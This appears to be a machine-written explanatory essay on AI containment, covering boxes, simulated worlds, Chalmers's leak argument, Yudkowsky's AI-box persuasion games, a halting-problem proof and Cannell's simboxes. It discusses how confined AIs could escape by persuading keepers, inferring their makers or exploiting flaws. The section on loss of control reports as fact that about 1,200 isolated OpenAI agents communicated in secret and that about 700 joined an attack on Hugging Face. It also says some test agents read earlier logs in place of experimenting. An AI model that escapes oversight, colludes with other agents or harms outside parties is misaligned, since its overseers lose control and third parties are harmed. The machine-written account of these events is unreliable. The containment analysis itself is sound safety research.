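# Containing simulated intelligences, and how the odds change when there are many AI populations

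## Boxes, simulated worlds and the risk of escape

AI containment is the attempt to keep an artificial intelligence where it can do no harm while people study or use it. Writers also call it confinement or boxing. A box is any arrangement that limits what an AI can affect or learn about outside the computer it runs on. Some boxes are ordinary security software. The most ambitious proposal is a simulated world that AIs perceive and act in instead of ours.

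If an AI might be dangerous and nobody can tell in advance, it seems sensible to test it somewhere it cannot hurt anyone. People who have thought about this for years disagree on whether such a place can exist. Most of the classic discussion imagines one AI behind one barrier. The problem changes if many teams each run their own AIs, in parallel and perhaps faster than real time, because a single containment failure anywhere may be enough to cause harm.

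### Sandboxes and worlds

Bloom and Multicore write in *AI Boxing (Containment)* that to contain an AI, its keepers must stop it both from interacting with the world at large and from convincing them to let it out. An AI escapes when it gains influence outside its box that its keepers did not intend, whether by technical means or by persuasion. A boxed AI that talks an engineer into carrying out its plan has escaped in this sense, even if every copy of it is still on the original machine.

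Programmers have long run untrusted software in sandboxes, which restrict a program's access to files, networks and other programs. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed guidelines for sandboxes fit for AI research, which would have to guard against information leaks, manipulation of the staff and cyberattacks from inside the container. According to *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), careful developers will test an AI of human level or above before they rely on it, but even the test may be unsafe, since some goals would give the AI a reason to tamper with the test, copy itself onto the internet or win over its operators.

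A sandbox of this kind mainly restricts what gets out. The AI inside usually knows about our world already, including what computers, companies and software tests are, because today's leading models learn from enormous quantities of human writing before anyone puts them in a sandbox. A simulated world in which AIs grow up would also restrict what gets in, since its inhabitants would learn everything they know from their surroundings. An AI whose whole experience takes place in such a world is a simulated intelligence. The word "simulated" describes the surroundings and implies nothing about whether the thinking is genuine. A population is a group of AIs that one team develops and runs together, apart from other such groups.

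A simulated world need not be a copy of ours, or even detailed. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers defined a virtual world as an interactive, computer-generated world. An ordinary video game meets this definition, but a film doesn't because viewers can't interact with it.

### Chalmers's argument about leaks

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) contains, within a few pages, the best-known case for raising AIs in simulated worlds and one of the best-known cases against relying on them. Most of the paper is about the intelligence explosion, the idea that machines able to design better machines would set off a rapid climb in ability. Chalmers's assessment of boxes depends on how intelligent the AI is, and he distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the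 most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Developers who have tried to give an AI good values will still want to check the result before letting it act freely in our world. Checking is risky if the AI has a body here, because it may injure people or compete with them for space and energy. Chalmers therefore suggests creating the early systems in virtual worlds, where they could act freely while their makers watched them in many different environments and inspected their processing. The makers could then decide whether to let the AIs have any contact with us. He calls the ideal version the leakproof singularity, in which the laws of the virtual world ensure that nothing an inhabitant does can cause a leak. In the film *The Matrix*, by contrast, a person can leave the simulation by swallowing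 a red pill. In principle, the AIs could go through many rounds of improvement inside the virtual world, all the way to superintelligence.

He then argues that a world from which nothing leaks out would be useless to its makers, because they could learn nothing from it. They must at least observe it, and as soon as they do, information passes from the simulation into our world and affects whoever sees it.

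Observing the AIs is riskier when people can also release them. The makers will presumably keep some means of giving the AIs more access, since many of the benefits of advanced AI depend on it, and the people who control that access could be persuaded to grant it. An AI+ that knows of its keepers and can talk to them could offer them cures for diseases and an end to poverty. Chalmers expects persuasion to be straightforward for a superintelligence. Even without conversation, a superintelligence that has read human texts can use them to model human psychology, and then behave in ways that lead its observers to release it.

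So the keepers must also stop knowledge of us from leaking in. They should not talk to the AIs or give them any information about humanity, and should leave as few signs as possible that anyone designed their world. Some information still gets through, because the AIs can infer things about the designers from the design. A superintelligence might find hints that its makers thought they had removed, or form a plan based on the mere possibility that designers exist. Chalmers writes of a superintelligence in a virtual world that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will," and concludes that the leakproof singularity is unattainable.

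Much of the argument's force comes from the definition of superintelligence. Few people would expect mice to keep humans imprisoned, and if the gap in intelligence is that wide, the conclusion is hard to resist. But even if some information always gets out, it doesn't follow that the AI always does. The AI must also want to leave, and it must understand its observers well enough to influence them. The premises about that understanding are weaker than the conclusion. An AI that knows human psychology could plausibly win its release. For an AI that has never encountered human language, Chalmers says only that it might find clues and might devise strategies, which is not enough to show that escape is almost certain. Anyone who hopes to contain a simulated intelligence will want to challenge the argument on this point.

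He is much more hopeful about the lower grades, AI and AI+. He thinks it reasonable to expect at least an initial period in which people can observe these systems without giving them control over anything. Using virtual worlds is not foolproof, but he judges it almost certainly safer than building AI in physical bodies, and he recommends it without reservation for that reason. This leaves open how virtual worlds compare with a well-made sandbox containing an AI that has no body.

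Chalmers lists the drawbacks of confining AIs to a simulated world. The host computer limits how fast and how capable they can become. Simulating an entire physical world, or a brain down to its microphysics, would take vast computing power. A design that needs less would run the world's simple physics as one process and the minds as another, much as video games do now. AIs in such a world would look inside their own heads and find no brains, and Chalmers expects them to conclude, as Descartes did, that mind and body are separate. They would also have trouble improving themselves, since they could not access the processes that produce their thoughts. He does not consider this much of a loss, because an intelligence explosion that stalls inside the simulation gives its makers time to study the early systems.

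If the makers find that the AIs have undesirable properties, they can leave them in isolation. Switching the simulation off may be unacceptable, because Chalmers would count it as a form of genocide if the AIs are conscious. The makers can instead slow the simulation's clock and meanwhile work on other systems in other virtual worlds. If the AIs seem helpful, the makers remove the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later connecting the AIs to bodies in our world and giving them access to their own code.

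A footnote condenses his advice into seven maxims, which combine confinement with other safeguards. Developers should begin with AI based on human brains if they can, and otherwise give AIs human-friendly values. They should also make the first AIs averse to creating successors, and everyone should go slow. The other three maxims concern the box: create AI in virtual worlds, allow no red pills, and minimize input.

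### Support for two camps

Taken alone, Chalmers's sentence about superintelligence sounds pessimistic, and many later pessimists build on his work. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, set out to formalize the problem and proposed a more secure protocol, but claimed only that it might delay harm while people benefited from the AI. He later restates this position in IAI's *The AI containment problem*, where he calls long-term secure confinement unlikely and hopes to win researchers "a little more time". Bloom and Multicore report a similar view, that a box is unlikely to hold a generally intelligent AI in the long term.

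The same pages equally support the case for virtual worlds. If early systems are safer in a virtual world than loose in ours, developers have a reason to build one, whether or not it could contain the most capable systems. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* makes a similar case in its abstract for confined AIs that only answer questions, calling them "not particularly safe" but strictly safer than general AIs. Those who want to raise AIs in ignorance of humanity can also take the maxim about minimizing input to its limit.

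The two camps disagree, then, partly because they have different AIs in mind and partly because they want the simulation for different purposes. A simulation meant to contain an AI has to hold for as long as the AI is dangerous. One meant to test an AI has to hold only until the people running it have learned what they need to know, though it must also produce behaviour that carries over to the real world. Chalmers wanted simulations to serve both purposes. His pessimism about superintelligence weakens the case for containment far more than the case for testing weaker systems.

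Chalmers mostly kept his view after 26 commentaries on the paper appeared. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he praises Yampolskiy's analysis and says he has little to add. He does refine the point about observation in a remark to another commentator, the philosopher Jesse Prinz. He suggests that superintelligent beings might run millions of simulations unwatched and collect statistics at the end, and might well find ways to keep these simulations from endangering them. The greatest danger of leakage, he says, comes from simulations that somebody observes. Statistics are still information, so this makes leakage a matter of degree, and a channel that carries little enough information might be tolerable. However, his example assumes superintelligent keepers, so it may not apply to human ones.

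Chalmers's one disagreement with Yampolskiy matters more for a world of many AIs, because even a perfect box in one laboratory does not confine an AI that another laboratory builds without one. He attributes to Yampolskiy the view that keepers should never release a confined AI, even one they have reason to think benign. Chalmers doubts this because he thinks somebody will probably build an unconfined AI+ anyway as technology advances, and it is better if the first one is benign.

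### Escape and catastrophe

"The risk of escape" can mean several different numbers, and people often switch between them when arguing about containment. Let *p* be the chance that one population escapes in a given period, such as a year. Chalmers's "almost certainly" is a claim about *p* for a superintelligence that wants to leave. The choice of period matters when a simulation runs fast, because a population running at a hundred times real time experiences a century in one calendar year.

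With *N* populations, the chance that at least one escapes is never smaller than the largest individual chance, and it rises as *N* grows unless a shared flaw makes them all fail together. With enough populations, it can be close to 1 even when each box is unlikely to fail.

Neither figure is the chance of disaster. For that one also needs *c*, the chance that catastrophe follows, given that at least one population has escaped:

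chance of catastrophe through escape = chance of at least one escape × *c*

Catastrophe can be more likely even when escape is less likely, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of some escape this year, but the AIs are weak, so *c*, the chance that escape leads to catastrophe, is one in a thousand. The chance of catastrophe is 0.09 percent. Now suppose excellent boxes hold much stronger AIs, so that the chance of any escape is only 1 percent but *c* is one half. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 percent, more than five times as high.

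Policy writers use a related term, loss of control, but define it in different ways. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) applies it when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which could happen while the system is still in its box. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) requires a failure of human oversight with "potentially catastrophic" consequences, so the failure counts even if no catastrophe follows. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the stricter definition of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which the AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An AI that escaped but was shut down the next day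 would not meet that definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a scale that runs from deviation, through "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but which people can still contain, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe, as human extinction would be.

The evidence on current systems gives some reason to treat *p* and *c* separately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR, an independent evaluator, judged that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, and expected the robustness to increase substantially within months. In July 2026, many agents did escape, but the escape did not become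 a catastrophe. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face.

That outcome is weak evidence about stronger systems, for which *c* may be far higher, and the literature contains no estimate of it. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and they warn against reading it as a probability. They had two studies on whether AIs can copy and sustain themselves without help, an ability that would make an escape much harder to reverse, and the findings pointed in opposite directions.

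Unlike *p*, *c* also depends on the state of the world outside the box. Gruetzemacher argues that hardening infrastructure in advance, for instance by giving people a physical way to shut down energy systems quickly, could make recovery possible, though extremely costly, in some situations where it would otherwise be impossible.

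## The view that no box holds a mind far smarter than its keepers

In his case against virtual worlds, Chalmers gave little reason to think that a superintelligence could understand keepers it had never heard of. Other writers have tried to fill this gap or to show that boxes must fail for some other reason. Their best-known arguments are a short story about a civilization inside a simulation, a series of games in which one person tries to talk another into opening a box, a theorem about the limits of computer programs, and an inference from AIs in boxes to people in a simulated universe. The story and the games undermine some common hopes about boxes, but the theorem and the inference are much weaker than they look.

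### A civilization that decodes its makers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on AI risk, has argued since at least 2002 that people could not hold a much smarter mind captive. His *That Alien Message* (2008) is a story told from inside the box. Its heroes are humans in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand, rather than one in a million, is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, each becoming brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The timing looks regular only from Earth. If a brighter star counts as a one and a dimmer star as a zero, the changes form a message arriving at one bit per second.

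The flickering stops after about a month and a half, having transmitted 4,194,304 bits. That is half a megabyte, about the size of a small photograph. The bits form a grid 512 cells wide and 256 cells high, with 32 bits per cell. After years of work, scientists still have two leading theories. One is that the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step under fixed rules.

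Ten years later the stars flicker again. The first 128 bits of the new image fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and don't match what the leading automaton theories predict. Ten years after that, a third image shows how the movements speed up and slow down, and the physicists have to make a major correction to their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. This civilization has worked out much of the physics of another universe from four images, about two megabytes in all.

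Over the following millennia the humans notice that some of the objects are alive, and that these creatures are trying to teach them to say "rock". They infer that their teachers are rather slow, and that their universe is a simulation on the teachers' computer. A million years pass before the teachers explain how to signal back. The humans study them, pretend to be stupid, and eventually win their freedom and the power to act in the outer world. From when the teachers start talking to them until the end, three days pass for the teachers and half a billion years for the humans.

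Half a billion years pass inside during three days outside, so time runs about 61 billion times faster inside. One second for the makers is more than 1,900 years for the humans. Images that reach Earth ten years apart leave the makers' machine about five thousandths of a second apart, so for the makers the first five are a fraction of a second of video.

The humans escape because Yudkowsky grants them speed, numbers, intelligence and a channel that carries information in from the makers' world. Speed matters a great deal, since at a hundred times real time, three days outside would give the inhabitants only 300 days, and they would need five million outside years to get their half a billion years. Numbers help too, because all of humanity works on the first image. Later, while most people lie frozen, a crew of nine at a time keeps the project going until a hundred million people have served.

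Individual intelligence contributes less than one might expect. For most of the story, the best minds are about as good as the best our world has produced, only more common. The story is therefore relevant to AIs well below superintelligence. A laboratory that ran a million human-level AIs at a thousand times real time would get a billion years of thought in each calendar year, even if no single AI were cleverer than its keepers.

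Yudkowsky agrees with some sceptics of the story that there must be a limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data, but he uses an idealized method of reasoning called Solomonoff induction to show how high that limit is. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data and favours short ones. A program *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2 to the power of −*L*. On average, each new bit of data can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so a program of *L* bits needs at least about *L* bits of evidence to overtake its rivals. If the laws of a universe could be written in 10,000 bits, a figure invented here for illustration, a single image in the story would contain more than 400 times as many bits as those laws.

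This is an upper limit, and Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will ever come close to using its observations that efficiently. No real computer could run Solomonoff induction, since it requires infinite computing power. Repetition in the data adds no information, and a bit uncorrelated with some fact gives no information about that fact. But he claims that human scientists fall so far short of the limit that their performance is weak evidence of what a better mind could do.

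He illustrates the claim with a falling apple. He writes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps behind Newton's theory. The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 with the essay *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal accepts that the first frames rule out a great many possible worlds. Two frames might suggest solid objects in three dimensions, and three might suggest acceleration. After that, the information gained from each new frame falls quickly, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

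More frames would not reveal why the apple falls. In Newton's theory all masses attract one another, so two apples falling side by side should drift together. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the force between them is less than three trillionths of a newton, and in ten seconds each would move about a billionth of a metre towards the other. (titotal gives a distance roughly ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the point.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. The camera would record two apples falling in parallel, which is evidence against Newton to an observer who has never heard of the Earth. Simpler explanations would also fit, such as the camera being on an accelerating spaceship. Physicists told such explanations apart by building equipment that isolates one variable at a time. To tell Einstein's theory from Newton's,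 they needed even finer measurements, such as the bending of starlight near the Sun by about a two-thousandth of a degree.

titotal then reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and of grass are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory of gravity. This matters for simulated worlds in general. The laws inside are whatever the programmers chose, so an AI that has mastered them may still know very little about the physics outside.

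titotal reads the apple remark as a claim that the AI would rank the right theory highly, which is more than Yudkowsky wrote. For escape, though, the ranking matters, since an AI can hardly build a plan on a truth that sits somewhere in a list of a million hypotheses. The essay does less harm to the story itself, where the humans receive images for millennia and then lessons. titotal also concedes that no real AI would be so starved of data.

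Real AIs can now find some of the laws of an unfamiliar world if they have instruments to experiment with. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a test in which the agency's staff built five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike anything on Earth. They gave AI systems three to six instruments and up to 24 hours to work out the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship in a world of causes and effects. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither found more than three rules, and there were some rules that no model found.

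ARIA counted each model's best run out of three and did not subtract points for wrong rules, so a high score doesn't mean that the AI could tell its correct theories from its mistaken ones. But scores had risen steeply over the previous six months. In early runs, some agents read the logs of earlier attempts when they could reach them, instead of doing experiments and deducing the rules. This suggests that a careless leak of information into a box may matter more than the AI's ability to deduce.

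Jacob Cannell, who has proposed testing AIs in simulated worlds, replies to *That Alien Message* that its plot depends on the makers revealing themselves. In the worlds he proposes, information enters only during construction and afterwards flows only outward. The story partly supports him. Its humans have an average IQ of 140 and include several living physicists of Einstein's rank, yet they have no idea that they live in a simulation until the makers start flashing the stars at them. They later learn about the makers' minds only by watching and talking to them.

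The reply works only if the keepers follow Chalmers's advice to keep knowledge of themselves out of the box, and never intervene in a way the inhabitants could notice. The keepers would also have to give up most of what people want from advanced AI, because an AI that knows nothing about our world can't cure our diseases. And the reply doesn't help with today's leading models, which already know about us from their training and don't need to deduce human psychology from scant evidence.

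### Talking the way out

If the keepers do talk to the AI, containment also depends on whether it can persuade them to release it. By 2002 Yudkowsky had often heard the proposal to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with one text channel to its programmers, until they were convinced that it was safe. He answered that a mind much better than ours would convince them even if it was unsafe. When some people told him that no words could make them open the box, he offered to play the AI and to pay them if he failed.

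After the first two games he wrote down a set of rules. One player plays the AI and the other plays a gatekeeper, who alone has the power to release it. They talk by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none and can drop out of character. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let the AI out. Other rules favour the AI player, who decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs within the fiction, such as whether a cancer cure offered by the AI works. The gatekeeper cannot talk the decision over with friends or hand it to a committee. Neither player may reveal more than the outcome unless both agree.

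Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean played in July with $20 at stake. Both let the AI out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games, against people who had offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars. These players seemed more curious than convinced that nothing could persuade them. He won the first game and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose. Justin Corwin played the AI in another 26 games, with no time limit, against people he approached himself. According to LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate has taken place, gatekeepers let Yudkowsky and Corwin out in many games but not all.

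These results show that an argument can change someone's mind even when that person couldn't imagine one that would. People who can't imagine such an argument often conclude that none exists, and at least two who reasoned this way were proved wrong within a few hours. Yudkowsky argues in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that failing to think of such an argument shows only that a person hasn't found it yet.

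We can learn much less from these games about how often a real box would fail. Three releases in five games are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, and even that range assumes that the gatekeepers were a random sample, whereas Yudkowsky's had volunteered. Volunteers may be unusually open to argument, or unusually willing to do what their character would do in the story. In the first two games, letting the AI out cost the gatekeepers $10 or $20 and harmed nobody. Both of Yudkowsky's losses came in games with far more money at stake, but those players also had different motives, so it is hard to say how much the money mattered. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

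Secrecy makes the results of the games even harder to interpret. Yudkowsky imposed it because anyone who read a transcript could say that the winning argument would never have worked on them. That concern is fair, but without transcripts, outsiders can't judge whether the argument would have worked on a trained guard who believed that lives depended on the answer. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* compares the games with real prisons, where guards seldom voluntarily release prisoners, even those more intelligent than they are. It argues that Yudkowsky probably couldn't talk a prison guard into freeing him within a few hours, and that the results of the games are therefore suspect.

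The comparison also has limits. No prisoner has ever been as much smarter than the guards as a superintelligence would be. Most guards have no authority to release anyone, while the game's rules give the gatekeeper that authority. The person playing the AI was only human, and had hours instead of years. If human players sometimes win, a far better persuader would presumably win more often, though nobody can say how much more. The games are mainly evidence against a box that one person can open after an unlimited conversation with whatever is inside. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers but said he had no time to play them.

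### A theorem about harm

Keepers who distrust their own judgement might prefer a program that checks in advance whether an AI's actions will hurt anyone. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove that no program can do this correctly in every case. They model a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that receives data *D* about the state of the world and acts on the world through its output. They then define two functions:

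- Harm(*R*, *D*) returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* would harm humans, and FALSE if it would not.
- Control(*R*, *D*) blocks *R* if Harm returns TRUE, and lets it run if Harm returns FALSE.

A solution to the containment problem must always finish and always be right, for every program and every input. The proof that no solution exists relies on the halting problem, which is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem can't be solved. If a checker could always tell, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

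Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Assume that Harm exists, always finishes and is always right.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions: run *T* on *I*, then run HarmHumans, a routine that certainly harms people and takes a finite time.
3. Running *T* on *I* harms nobody, because *T* has no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people only if it reaches its second instruction.
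4. It reaches the second instruction if *T* halts on *I*, and never reaches it if *T* runs forever.
5. Now apply Harm to HaltHarm, with *T* and *I* as the input. It returns TRUE if *T* halts and FALSE if *T* doesn't.
6. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

The paper extends this argument to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program, on input as complex as the world itself, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms humans. The paper concludes that the containment problem is incomputable.

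The proof is sound, but it doesn't depend on intelligence. HaltHarm is a very stupid program. A similar argument shows that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever print the letter A. Rice's theorem, which the paper also cites, extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs every day without any formal guarantee of safety, and are confident for all practical purposes that nothing terrible will follow. They doubt that this confidence can extend to a superintelligence. They may well be right, but their proof doesn't support that doubt.

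Keepers also need to check only the program they are about to run, not every possible program. The paper's example of undecidability is the busy beaver, a program that writes as many symbols on a blank tape before halting as any program of its size can. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021 the case of machines with five internal states was still unsettled, because nobody had managed to analyse about 40 of them. An online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Undecidability doesn't rule out solving any particular case, although a superintelligence would be vastly harder to analyse than a five-state machine.

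Keepers can also restrict which programs they run. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has some desired property, works when a program is written with the proof in mind. The authors reply that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way. That is plausible for the AI, but the software of the box can be much simpler. Keepers can also set a time limit. No method can tell for every program whether it will ever halt, but keepers can find out whether a program halts within a million steps by running it in isolation for that long.

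In the paper, containment requires a control strategy that stops the machine when it would do harm and lets it act whenever it would not. Without the second requirement, keepers could solve the problem by blocking everything. A less extreme policy is to run only programs that someone has proved safe. This policy never approves a harmful program and is consistent with the theorem, but it must refuse infinitely many harmless programs. If it refused only finitely many, the keepers could list those as exceptions and would then have the perfect checker that the theorem rules out.

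Limited outputs change the problem even more. The proof depends on a program that can call HarmHumans, and a box is meant to remove such operations. If the AI can only answer yes or no to one question, its keepers only need to make sure that they can accept what they would do after either answer, without predicting anything about its thinking. With 20 bits of output, there are about a million possible messages, a long but finite list to examine. A thousand yes-or-no questions, however, give the AI a thousand bits, and the number of possible messages then has 302 digits. Extremely limited outputs would also deprive people of most of the benefits that made them want a superintelligence.

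Alfonseca and colleagues draw a modest practical conclusion. They write that, in the best case, people deciding whether a machine is harmful would face an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero, just as programmers accept approximate answers to other incomputable problems. For a population that relies on such a check, *p* would be above zero, but that could mean one in a billion or nine in ten. The harder problem may lie in a premise the researchers grant for the sake of argument, that people could write down precisely what counts as harm.

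### From "no sure box" to "every box fails"

Yampolskiy (2022), in *Hacking the Simulation*, applies the pessimistic view of containment to our own universe. He argues that if nobody can contain a generally intelligent AI in the long term, then intelligent beings inside a simulation can in principle get out. If we are such beings, we should be able to escape, at least with the help of a superintelligent AI. It also follows, he argues, that if simulated beings can't escape, then AI containment is possible. He calls this an important theoretical result for AI safety.

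The logic is valid, but neither direction gives us much to act on. The hopeful one requires knowing that we live in a simulation and that escape from it is impossible. Nobody is known to have escaped, but that would also be true if the simulation were breakable and nobody had broken it, or if there were no simulation. Even a proof would show only that some makers, with unknown resources, had built one inescapable box. Their success might not carry over to AI, because they might never look inside their box, while an AI's keepers want answers from it.

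The other direction starts from the premise that AI is uncontainable in the long term, which Yampolskiy takes from the literature on containment. The arguments in that literature show that nobody has a box that is certain to hold. A much stronger claim is that every box has a flaw some possible mind could exploit. This is plausible for complicated software, since, as Yampolskiy notes, most known software has bugs. A still stronger claim is that every box will fail against the AI actually inside it while people still need it to hold. For that to happen, the AI must be able to find the flaw and reach it from inside, and it must want to exploit it. Yampolskiy writes about whether escape is possible, and he expects the chance that we ever find a way out of our own simulation to be much lower than the chance that we are in one.

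"In the long term" also covers very different levels of danger. Suppose a box has a constant 0.1 percent chance of failing each year. It is almost certain to fail eventually, so it can't contain a mind in the long term, but it has an even chance of lasting 693 years. If the keepers improve the box so that the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total risk stays below 2 percent forever. But if the constant 0.1 percent applies to each year the AIs experience, and they run at a thousand times real time, the 693 years pass in about eight months. The yearly risk also rises as an AI grows more capable, and much of the disagreement is about whether boxes or minds will improve faster.

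None of this justifies assuming that *p* is small for a superintelligence. An engineer might think there is a one-in-five chance that the pessimists are right and no box can hold such an AI, and be 99 percent confident that a particular box will hold if they are wrong. The overall chance of escape is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 20.8 percent. Twenty percentage points of that come from the chance that the pessimists are right. Better engineering could remove at most the other 0.8 points, unless it also gave people a reason to reject the pessimists' view.

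## The view that AIs raised in a simulated world can be contained

Jacob Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) proposes raising AIs in a simulated world without letting them learn that we exist. They would take that world for the only one, so they would have no wish to leave it and would not know how to. Cannell agrees with the pessimists that it could be difficult to contain even a moderately superhuman AI that had absorbed much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation, and he advises against trying.

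### A community that believes it is human

Cannell first published the idea in 2010, in *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*. He proposed raising a community of AIs, loosely modelled on the human brain, in a virtual universe where they would rationally believe they were human. People working on friendly AI had usually assumed instead that an AI would know what it was and know about the humans outside, and then asked how to give it good goals. Cannell compared his proposal to the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero grows up on a television set without knowing it. The operators could listen to the AIs' thoughts and pause or rewind their world.

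He sketched several kinds of world. In an "atheist" world, everything would be consistent and the makers would never make open contact, though they might influence events through dreams or by playing minor characters. In a theistic world, a false god would command the inhabitants to get on with their work and would steer them away from dangerous discoveries. A science fiction or fantasy setting would also work if it allowed the science that the makers wanted done.

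That condition caused trouble because the community of 2010 was supposed to work for us on technologies such as faster computers and uploading (copying human minds onto computers), and inhabitants who study computers may start to think about simulations. Cannell suggested changing the facts of their world so that brains seemed more powerful and computers weaker, which would delay their invention of AI. He saw that too many such changes would make their research useless in our world. As a compromise, he suggested putting brain researchers in a world with feeble computers, and computer researchers in another where brains seemed far more powerful than ours.

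Most of the readers who replied were unconvinced. One asked whether a group of ten-year-olds could fool a brilliant adult manipulator in a similar way. Another expected the AI to talk its creators into releasing it, and Cannell answered that an AI was unlikely to try if it didn't believe it had creators. A third objection was that people are mostly friendly towards those about as powerful as themselves, so an AI that thinks like a human might treat weaker beings badly. Cannell agreed that a friendly AI would have to meet a higher standard than human morality, and said he meant the simulation as an addition to other safeguards. By 2022 he no longer relied on AIs being friendly because they thought they were human, and instead saw the simulation as a way to find out whether they were friendly.

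### What a simbox tests

A simbox, short for simulation sandbox, is a simulated world built to test whether AI designs are capable and altruistic. The AIs that live in it do no work for us. A design is what an AI starts with before it learns anything, including its overall structure, its way of learning and its built-in drives. Many individuals can grow up from one design, as identical twins grow up from one set of genes. The makers watch how the individuals turn out and keep or reject the design.

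The makers can measure capability by how well the agents survive and master their surroundings. To measure altruism, they need situations in which one agent's choice matters a great deal to others and its own interests conflict with theirs. Cannell would have panels of human judges score these choices, then train narrow AI systems to predict the judges' scores so that the method could cover far more cases. In his favoured designs, a young agent starts out selfish, driven to learn and to gain power over its surroundings, and concern for others gradually takes over as it matures, so a low altruism score in childhood would not rule out a design.

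He describes a final test for the most promising designs. One agent gains enough power to rule its world. It can then either revive all the others and empower them permanently, at the cost of its own life, or keep permanent power at their expense. The makers could also copy the other agents, living and dead, out of several such worlds and ask each which winner's world it would rather live in.

Agents are generally born in the simulation and die there, though Cannell would have the makers store those that might matter morally. What an agent has learned passes to other worlds or to ours only if the makers decide the benefit justifies the risk. For most agents, he would allow only a few bits to pass, such as a score, or none.

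Observers get much more than a few bits of information from Cannell's simulations. The judges can search an agent's thoughts, and Cannell sees little risk even in broadcasting the simulations like television. Chalmers worried about information leaking out through observation, and Cannell does not prevent this. He relies on the agents' ignorance to make it harmless, because an agent that doesn't suspect it has an audience has no reason to try to influence one.

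The makers would run many worlds in parallel, partly to save money. The chips that run AI have little memory for their speed, so running many copies of a mind that share most of what they have learned is much cheaper than running many separate minds. Cannell estimated in 2022 that a cluster of 1,000 chips could run 100 to 1,000 such agents in real time or faster. A hundred near-identical people in one village would look odd, so each copy could have its own world. The main remaining oddity would be that each copy learned almost a hundred times too fast, because it also learned from the experience of the other 99. The makers would shut down worlds they learned little from and start new branches from the useful ones.

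Sharing memory makes the test less informative than it would be with the same number of independently raised agents. If 300 independently raised agents all make the altruistic choice, the makers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such agents would choose selfishly in those conditions. But a hundred copies that share most of their memories are more like one agent that has lived a hundred lives. If one copy has a hidden flaw, the others probably have it too. To get the statistical benefit of many trials, the makers would have to raise many agents separately.

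### A genius in an ancient village

The case for containment rests on Cannell's claim that an adult agent's abilities depend on its design, how much computation has gone into its learning, and how much knowledge it had to learn from. A simbox is a way to search for the best design, but the agents inside have little to learn from. A design that would produce a superhuman mind with our libraries to learn from could therefore produce a harmless one in the simbox.

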